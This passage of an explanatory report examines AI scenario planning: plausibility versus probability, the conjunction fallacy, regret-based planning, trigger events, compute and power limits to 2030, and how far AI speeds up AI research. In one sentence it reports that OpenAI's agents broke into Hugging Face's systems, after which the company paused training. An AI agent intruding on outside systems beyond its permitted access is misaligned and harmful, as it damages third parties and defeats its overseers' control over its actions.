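Like the British, Canadian and OECD writers, the Anthropic Institute's researchers claim only that each of their futures is plausible. That may be enough to find the weak points in a plan, but a ministry deciding how much to spend preparing for each future needs some idea of how likely each one is.

### What plausibility requires

A plausible scenario has to meet three conditions. Its parts must be consistent, so it can't combine a worldwide pause in AI development with a race to train the largest model. There must be a way for events to lead to it from the present in the time available. A country without large data centres couldn't train the world's best model next year, but it might by 2030 if it started building now. The scenario must also stay within known limits, such as how many chips and how much electricity will be available.

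Extrapolating a trend can produce an implausible scenario. For example, if training compute kept growing fivefold each year, it would outgrow the supply of chips by 2030, whereas a scenario in which a chip shortage slows that growth is plausible.

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2013) treats plausibility as a central test of a scenario's quality and examines how it differs from probability, consistency and desirability. Desirability is easy to confuse with the others, but disliking a future doesn't make it less plausible.

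| Statement about 2030 | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | The value will be this | A different value in 2030 |
| Trend line with an error band | If growth continues as before, the value will probably fall in this range | A value outside the range, or a reason to expect the pace to change |
| Plausible scenario | This could happen | A contradiction, a missing cause or a broken limit |

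METR's 95% range for the doubling time reflects how precisely it measured the past pace, and doesn't account for a change in that pace. Even at the fast end of the range, 166 days, extending the trend from April 2025 gives a horizon of about 20 hours for November 2026, half the reported figure. A scenario can include a change of pace even when past data give no sign of one.

Scenario writers say much less when they call a future plausible than when they give it a probability, because a future with a 2% chance and one with a 60% chance can both be plausible. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, a good scenario in the Oxford method of scenario planning is plausible rather than probable, and the purpose is to stretch the imagination.

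### Five likely steps make an unlikely story

Suppose a scenario ends in 2030 with British accountancy firms employing half as many junior staff as today. It has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving at its recent pace | 80% | 80% |
| It becomes reliable enough to prepare accounts alone | 80% | 64% |
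| Regulators let firms use it that way | 80% | 51% |
| Most firms adopt it | 80% | 41% |
| They cut junior jobs instead of taking on more work | 80% | 33% |

The chance of the whole story is the product of the five:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance of coming true. Each step would need a probability of about 87% for the scenario to have an even chance.

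The 33% is the chance of junior accountants losing their jobs in this particular way. They could also lose them because a weaker AI, which still needs supervision, lets one accountant do the work of two. If all the other routes together add 15%, the chance of the outcome is 48%. Sceptics sometimes overlook other routes when they dismiss an outcome by multiplying a long list of probabilities. They can also set the individual probabilities too low by forgetting that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. Once AI is reliable and legal, for instance, firms may be almost certain to adopt it. Someone who gives every step 50% will put any five-step scenario at about 3%.

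### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely. If A and B are two events, then

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because B also happens in every case where A and B both do. People often judge the combination to be more likely anyway, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, found it among people who forecast for a living. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate for both events together was more than three times the estimate for the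 suspension alone. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of very high answers.)

| Who answered | Outcome | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls 30% (cause: a dramatic rise in prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| 245 students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people (cause: a Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

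Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people who read about a cause and its effect naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. The answer is often high, which raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. In another of their experiments, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the same mistake when the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men, which removed the causal link.

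A cause is especially persuasive if it explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader. Writers of detailed AI scenarios look for such causes. A US government takeover of the country's leading AI company may seem far-fetched on its own. It seems more believable after a chapter in which foreign spies steal the company's best model, even though the theft is one more thing that has to happen for the scenario to come true. *AI 2027* contains many causal links of this kind.

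One objection is that the forecasters took "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers that each group saw only one version of the question, so nobody had a reason to read it that way. Another objection is that "probable" can mean roughly "believable" in everyday speech. Wording probably does matter, since people make the mistake much less often when asked how many cases out of a hundred. But Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in a choice between bets. They asked 59 people to bet on one of two sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The first was red-green-red-red-red, and the second was the same sequence followed by another green. 63% chose the second, even though it can appear only if the first does.

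These experiments used single sentences and mostly very small probabilities, and the size of the effect varied a lot. They don't show how far a 50-page scenario would shift someone's estimate of an event that already has a 20% or 30% chance. They do suggest, as a simple precaution, estimating the chance that the ending comes about by any route before reading the story.

The same bias makes failure hard to imagine. In the accountancy example, there is a 67% chance that at least one step fails, but it could be any of the five steps, for many reasons, none of which makes as good a story as the plan working. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities from scenarios favour an outcome with one smooth path over an equally likely outcome that could happen in many ways, each improbable.

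### The case for leaving probabilities out

The British and OECD writers have different reasons for giving no odds. The Government Office for Science, which treats likelihood as out of scope, says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will contain elements of each or move from one to another. Scenarios can be given probabilities that add up to 100% only if they don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. The five British scenarios overlap and leave out some possibilities, so anyone who wanted to give them odds would first have to draw boundaries between them and add a category for everything else.

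Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the OECD's scenarios because they consider the course of AI too uncertain. The four scenarios nearly divide up the possible rates of progress, so overlap is a much smaller problem here.

*Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2004) argues that prediction can hardly deal with people who change what they do because of the information they receive. If a government hears that there is a 40% chance of mass unemployment and acts to prevent it, the estimate is out of date. A minister choosing a policy also has no use for an estimate of how likely they are to choose it.

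The most practical argument is that a planner can compare policies without probabilities. For example, a health service might have to decide how many administrative staff to train. The invented figures below show the gain or loss, in millions of pounds, compared with training the current number.

| Plan | AI disappoints | AI works well | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train as many as now | 0 | 0 | 100 |
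| Rely on AI and halve the training | −300 | +100 | 300 |
| Train slightly fewer, with the option to expand | −40 | +60 | 40 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any plan could have had there. Keeping training at its current level has no regret if AI disappoints, but a regret of 100 if AI works well. The flexible plan has a regret of at most 40 in either future, so a cautious health service could choose it without deciding how likely each future is.

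### The case for including them

That result depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose someone adds a third, in which AI fails badly after hospitals have come to depend on it. Training as many as now still costs nothing extra, the flexible plan loses 200 and relying on AI loses 1,000. The largest regrets for the three plans are now 100, 200 and 1,000, so the cautious choice is to change nothing. Adding this future reverses the decision whether its chance is 30% or one in a million. Planners who work without probabilities therefore still make a rough judgement of probability when they decide which futures are too unlikely to include.

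With only the original two futures, let p be the chance that AI works well. The average gains are:

- training as many as now: 0
- relying on AI: 100p − 300(1 − p) = 400p − 300
- the flexible plan: 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40

The flexible plan has the best average whenever p is between 40% and 87%. A health service that believes p is in this range doesn't need to argue about whether it is 55% or 70%. Many disputes over exact probabilities could probably be settled the same way, because the plan would be the same across a wide range. But if the health service thinks p is only 10%, the flexible plan loses 30 on average, so it is a poor choice even though it looks safe.

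Climate researchers argued publicly about the same question in 2001, after the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had published scenarios of future emissions and declined to call any of them most likely. In May, Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), published in Nature, that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in the same journal in July, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

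The IPCC (2007) later summarised both positions. Supporters of probabilities argued that if experts don't assign them, decision-makers will, without experts' techniques for controlling known biases in judgement. Opponents replied that when people don't know or don't agree how the system works, the experts' numbers may misrepresent the uncertainty.

The supporters soon had a good example in Wigley and Raper (2001), who published projections of global warming in Science fifteen days after Grubler and Nakicenovic's reply. Their method needed a probability for each emission scenario. Since the IPCC had given none, they assumed that all 35 were equally likely. They acknowledged that this produced an uneven spread of warming influences, because weighting each scenario equally does not weight each level of emissions equally.

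The same assumption of equal odds gives strange results for AI. Take-Off would have a 20% chance in the British set, and Progress Accelerates would have a 25% chance in the OECD's. In the Canadian set for security officials, superintelligence would have a 60% chance because the writers chose three stories about it. If the British office split Take-Off into two stories, one with an American victory and one with a Chinese one, their combined chance would be 33% instead of 20%, without any new evidence about AI. Scenario writers choose stories because they differ in interesting ways, so the number of stories about an outcome doesn't show how likely it is. A published set should at least warn readers about this.

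Even the British office's guidance has a separate exercise for "low probability, high impact events". Planners would find it hard to avoid judging probabilities, so their choice is mostly whether to state those judgements or leave them implicit.

### Ways to combine the two

*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) traces the history of both words and argues that scenario planners should stop treating them as alternatives, because the either/or debate has hidden many useful ways to combine them. Dessai and Hulme suggest combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. For example, analysts could estimate the chance of a serious accident with and without an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety standards, without estimating how likely the agreement is.

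Probabilities can also be used to check scenarios. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) are sceptical of assigning probabilities to climate scenarios, but they accept that probability estimates can help show when a scenario departs sharply from past trends. They add that decision-makers may have good reason to expect such a departure. AI planners could use METR's time-horizon trend in this way. A scenario in which the time horizon stops growing tomorrow should include an explanation of what stopped it, but it shouldn't be excluded for departing from the trend.

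Researchers can also assign probabilities to scenarios after they are written. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares climate scenarios with a large number of simulated emission paths and finds that the highest-emission scenario, SSP5-8.5, is unlikely for the second half of this century. Researchers can still use it to study extreme warming, but they have less justification for presenting it as the expected future. They could assess the British AI scenarios in the same way once someone has defined which outcomes count as each scenario.

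### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Scenario planners often say their method makes people less overconfident. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker tested this with business students in experiments published in 1993. He asked them for ranges they were confident would contain some future value, before and after they worked with scenarios. Their ranges generally became wider. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow, but a wider range is better only if it contains the right answer more often.

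Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for countries such as Canada. The more ways they imagined for something to happen, the more likely they thought it was, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were more prone to this. Readers of five vivid AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake by giving each one 30%, for a total of 150%. Asking people to divide 100% among the futures, as the expert panel on AI did, keeps the total at 100%, but people may still give a vivid scenario too large a share.

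In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport experts to judge long-term infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. The experts tended to favour an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had read, and using several scenarios made flexible investments more attractive. Using scenarios did not consistently lower their confidence. This is fairly good evidence that scenarios change decisions, but it also means that whoever chooses the scenario can influence the decision.

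*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) tests a modified version of scenario planning, intended to improve the method, in a controlled experiment that simulated a scenario exercise. It reports that the modified version helped people take account of uncertainty that probabilities don't capture. None of these experiments shows that organisations using scenarios make better decisions years later, which is what a government most wants to know and the hardest thing to test.

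Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) argue in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that firms get the full benefit of scenario planning only if they link it to their other processes. A workshop may briefly widen participants' forecast ranges, but it won't matter much if the firm still budgets for a single future.

### Stress-testing, backcasting and shocks

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises for officials who use its AI scenarios, and probability plays a different part in each.

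**Stress-testing** checks an existing policy against all five scenarios. Officials ask what would help or hinder the policy in each, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to start, stop or change today. They then look for actions that recur across scenarios. Officials can find a policy's weaknesses without assigning probabilities to the scenarios, but they need probabilities when fixing those weaknesses costs money, because a ministry can't pay to fix every weakness in every scenario.

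In backcasting, officials describe the future the government wants in 2030, then work backwards to the present and list the actions that would have to come first. They also separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence. The aim is to stop present habits from limiting the plan.

The route to a desired future needs a probability, even though the desired future itself does not. A plan with five necessary steps, each 80% likely to succeed, has the same 33% chance as the accountancy story. If every step had an independent alternative that was also 80% likely to work, the chance of getting past each step would rise to 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), and the whole plan would have an 82% chance. Backcasting exercises should therefore spend at least as much time on alternatives as on the main route.

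**Shock exercises** cover three kinds of surprise: a policy that fails when officials expected it to work, a trend that stops, and an event that nobody expected. One of the office's examples is that safety checks agreed by governments and leading AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system in all its possible uses. Officials ask whether the shock would make some scenarios more likely, which is a question about probability even if nobody writes down a number.

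### The health department's unstated forecast

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care provides the most detailed public example of the scenarios in use. It adapted them to test its strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. It assumed high AI capability, and so left out the two slow scenarios, on the grounds that what matters for health and care is how Britain deploys, governs and gains value from AI.

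The department turned the other factors into questions about health. For access, it asked whether hospitals have the infrastructure to use AI at scale. For security, it asked whether rules could manage the risks without making Britain less competitive, and for global cooperation, whether the country would build or buy its AI. It examined each scenario's effects under the same headings (the health system, social care, patients' experience, staff and equity), which made the scenarios easier to compare.

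Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people in the AI industry and others about whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats each would bring. They coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and used the results to refine the scenarios. Asking whether a scenario is complete is a good check, because a nurse or a regulator may notice something the writers missed. Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests that extra detail would make a scenario seem more credible, so asking about credibility is a weaker check.

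In effect, the department gave slow progress a probability of zero for this exercise, while the expert panel gave it an average share of 28%. The two definitions of slow progress differ, and the department may have wanted to study only the futures that would strain the health service most. But the assumption matters if the results later influence spending.

The department also extended each scenario further into the future, towards more extreme conditions that it still considered plausible. Each extension adds steps, which makes the scenario less likely. That is acceptable in a stress test, which is meant to find where a system fails, but the extended scenarios would be a poor basis for deciding how many staff to train.

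### Choosing triggers in advance

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. They compare the problem with defence planning. The United States prepares for a war over Taiwan because it would be so serious, without waiting for experts to agree on how likely it is. Planners should likewise look for plausible AI futures that would have large consequences and for which preparation is inadequate.

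The researchers used the large language models GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus to write most of the review's text, while people gave direction, checked facts, and reviewed and revised the work. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is somewhat at odds with using three AI companies' products to draft it, but readers can still judge the advice on its reasoning.

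The comparison with defence is limited because armed forces, unlike most ministries, have large budgets for events that will probably never happen. An education department that tried to prepare for every serious and plausible AI future would soon have to choose between them, and it would then need at least rough odds.

Sarma and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to agree in advance on triggers, observable events that would make a government reconsider its plan. Their two examples are AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would call for a review of any plan that assumes advanced AI is far away.

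Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do and workforce policy on what happens in the labour market. The advice on security seems right. Waiting for the labour market to change is riskier, because training takes years and in two of the British scenarios large job losses begin suddenly in 2029. A labour ministry would do better to monitor AI capabilities as well.

Probabilities make triggers more informative. In this invented example, a planner estimates how likely AI is to complete projects that take several weeks by mid-2027 in each of three futures.

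| Future | Probability now | Chance of the trigger by mid-2027 | Probability if it happens | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 30% | 10% | 7% | 50% |
| Steady progress | 50% | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| Rapid progress | 20% | 90% | 39% | 4% |

The planner multiplies the first two numbers in each row, which gives 0.03, 0.25 and 0.18. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives the new probabilities. The trigger almost doubles the chance of rapid progress, and its absence nearly rules rapid progress out. Without probabilities, the planner would know to review the plan but not how much to change it. The planner can also use the calculation to choose triggers, since an event that is equally likely in every future would leave the probabilities unchanged.

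RAND's software trigger may be close. It is set at two working weeks, or 80 hours, which is one doubling from the horizon of about 40 hours reported in November 2026. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, AI could reach 80 hours between the end of March and the end of June 2027, at a 50% success rate on tidy, self-contained tasks. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as large as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, AI would reach 80 hours at an 80% success rate 14 months to two years later. A government that adopts the trigger should therefore specify the success rate, the kind of project and who will do the measuring before the result comes in.

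## What could bend the trends before 2030

Epoch AI's forecast to 2030 lists the most credible reasons the trends could break: a loss of confidence among investors, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research. The last would speed up progress, and the others would slow it down. Some scenario writers add that firms may be slow to adopt new AI systems, which would change AI's effects but not its abilities.

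### How large a training run could get

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) estimates the largest training run that each of several limits would allow by 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
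| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words or images) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Training has a built-in delay, called latency, because a computer has to finish one layer of a model before it starts the next. Larger models need more of these steps in sequence. Developers can process more data at once, but beyond a certain amount the extra data helps very little.

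Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They expected power to run short first, then chips, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

Their power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024 that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on chips needing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. They assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that simpler arithmetic would halve the energy needed, and that runs would last three times as long:

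27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

They also calculated that the best-supplied American company could devote about 8 GW to one run, assuming that ordinary data-centre work grows by 8% a year. The margin is thin, because at 11% growth, the top of the range of forecasts they cited, the company would have only about 5.5 GW. If runs stopped getting longer, as Epoch now expects, the run would need 17 GW.

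A later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, allows for this kind of uncertainty and estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4–16 GW. The study starts from 5 GW for all American AI data centres, divided roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore still looks possible, but would probably have to use several sites at once.

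The supply of chips was still growing steadily in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but the trend in training compute needs four- to fivefold growth a year. Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI warns that this may work for only a few more years.

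Suppose the leading developers together have a third of the world's AI compute. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the total grows 2.5-fold, they will have all of it in two years and four months. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. Speeding up production would be hard, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Each expansion takes longer to build

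Edelman and Ho argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that compute growth would slow soon, even though investors could in theory pay for far more compute. Returns are uncertain, so investors prefer to fund one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. The wait between these decisions grows as the expansions get larger.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
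|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. In 2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

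The argument is more convincing about the direction than about the date. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each gives about 2032. The 2035 date requires the delays to accumulate from one expansion to the next. Elsewhere in the article, the extra lead time is eight months per tenfold increase, and the writers accept it could be only four. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while most projects of that size take one to two years.

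The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still at least tripling their spending on compute each year. That isn't strong evidence against Edelman and Ho's argument, because the longest delays begin at a scale that developers are only now approaching. Edelman and Ho also expected training compute to keep growing fivefold for another year or two, as developers gave training a larger share of their chips.

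### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the efficiency of the developer's methods. Developers improve their methods by running experiments, which also use compute. If E is the compute spent on experiments, then

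rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−b) × E^a

Here a measures how much extra experiments help, and b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, A ends up growing at a/b times the same rate. Training compute and better methods therefore both depend on how fast compute grows, and so does the time horizon:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

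If compute growth slowed from two doublings a year (fourfold) to one (twofold), a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members use the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizons, mostly inferred from benchmark scores, rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models and the test covered only two families.

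They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projection, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date for the same horizon at 80% success fell seven years behind the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them remains to be made when the slowdown starts.

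The 2033 date is probably obsolete. From a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a working month is two doublings away. At the measured rates, AI would reach that between mid-2027 and early 2028, before much of the slowdown. The rule still makes a large difference to the 2030 forecast. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months through 2027 and every eight months after that, it will be about four working years at the end of 2030, instead of the 97 it would reach by doubling every four months throughout.

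The model's most important assumption is that only compute limits the discovery of better methods, so adding researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. METR's work inside Anthropic suggests otherwise, because METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to researchers' use of AI.

### When better AI does better research

Suppose AI does the research, and that the total research effort grows as A^k, where k measures how much better AI adds to that effort. Replacing E with A^k in the formula above gives

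growth rate of A ∝ A^(ak − b)

If ak is greater than b, each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. If b is greater, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, so each improvement takes longer than the last. Each doubling of A takes 10% less time than the one before when ak exceeds b by 0.15, and 30% longer when ak falls short by 0.38. The OECD chose these same ratios for Progress Accelerates and Progress Slows, so a modest change in poorly measured numbers separates two very different scenarios.

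The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, divides the automation of AI research into three stages. AI first takes over coding, then learns to choose experiments as well as the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Compute still limits experiments even when coding is faster, so AI progress usually speeds up on its own only if AI's skill at choosing experiments improves faster than ideas become harder to find.

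The simulations range from superintelligence within months of automating research to a feedback loop that stalls until more compute arrives. Lifland gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of full coding automation and 60% within three years. Both figures were higher than the model's, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Kokotajlo trusts the model's predictions of when coding will be automated more than its predictions of how fast AI will then progress to superintelligence. The mid-2026 version added the time needed to train a new model with the improved methods, which made the fastest outcomes less likely.

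That update also introduced another way to estimate when coding will be fully automated, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The AI Futures Project assumes that the gain (the uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 when coding is fully automated. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings.

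| Uplift in July 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | August 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | April 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | April 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | January 2030 |

The growth rate of uplift matters more than its current level, and is hard to measure. One source of evidence is Anthropic's staff surveys, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the two figures came from different groups, the first being 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code. The project also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates. It regards this as somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

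### How much AI speeds up research today

The leading laboratories' figures differ widely because they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers staff surveys and code, METR's Kwa (2026) uses the code figures to estimate researchers' output, and Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses the company's overall progress.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times |
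| Output reported by 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 (median) | 4 times |
| Kwa's estimate of Anthropic researchers' output | About 2.5 times |
| Overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress | No sustained doubling |

Kwa starts from the eightfold increase in code. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job is no faster, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. But AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI. After correcting for that and for smaller gains on the most important code, Kwa lowers the estimate to about 2.

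Research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

Without extra compute, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes overall progress only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. This explains how Anthropic's staff can feel several times faster while the company sees no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept this modelling.

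Self-reports of AI speedups deserve particular caution. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Newer tools are much better, but METR (2026) says their effect is very hard to measure accurately in an experiment, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

OpenAI publishes no overall figure. Before June, agents in its research organisation worked fewer hours in total than people. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. Epoch AI found that the value of the agents' computing was doubling roughly every month. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, not how much better the research is. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers rarely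 had agents do high-level planning.

Public evidence is weaker still. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex software. In spring 2026, on 8% of their working days, they produced more than an engineer could have produced alone in 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, since people without AI would have built less or built it differently. In August, METR (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in publicly recorded improvements to algorithms, which it called something of a puzzle. Laboratories may be keeping their best improvements secret, but outsiders can't check that.

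The evidence on research taste, which matters most for the loop, is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour and asked models what to do next. A second model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% by April 2026. The comparison favours AI because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. METR found Mythos 5.1 still below expert level at work that requires judgement, and doubted that the model could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

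What happened in 2026 is also disputed. Anthropic thinks the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring was a one-time event, and that later models have improved at the old pace. METR's finding of a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 may still be right, because its period includes the jump. As more months are added, METR's figure should fall if Anthropic is right and rise if the loop is speeding up.

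Companies can also slow research deliberately. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on a model called Astra. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59% within a week, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. Restrictions on one model may therefore slow AI progress less than they seem to, unless they also cover the compute they free.

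### Why firms may lag behind the technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if models improve quickly. Developers have to turn models into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. They compare AI with electric power. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because users will need evidence that it is safe.

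*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree less than their titles suggest. According to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, both sides accept that AI will remain a normal technology until a strong form of general intelligence exists. They disagree mainly about how soon that could happen.

A trend in AI capability can't be read as a trend in adoption, because adoption also depends on how reliable AI is and how much its mistakes cost. Suppose letting AI do a job alone saves a firm £50, but a mistake costs £1,000. The firm gains only if AI succeeds more than 95% of the time. If a mistake costs £100, a success rate above 50% is enough, so the same system could spread quickly through one industry and hardly at all in another.

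METR's curve gives a rough idea of how far AI is from the higher standard. With the slope estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to a 95% horizon of about 18 minutes. Raising the 95% horizon to eight hours would take nearly five more doublings, or until mid-2028 if both horizons double every four months. The curve is unreliable this far from its middle, and OpenAI's internal results suggest that reliability has been improving more slowly than a four-month doubling would imply.

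Some of the delay can therefore be estimated from the capability trend. The rest depends on liability law, union agreements, old computer systems and managers' willingness to reorganise work, none of which follows a trend that can be extrapolated. Extrapolating adoption itself doesn't solve the problem. In late 2025, leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, comparable to the whole world economy, by the end of 2031. Growth has to slow before then, but the trend doesn't show when.

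So far, people have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity. In a podcast about AI in 2040, an Epoch AI staff member called AI's spread "extraordinarily fast" and said that the expected roadblocks hadn't appeared. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years. Firms also don't need a new factory floor to use AI, and it can write much of the software that connects it to their existing systems.

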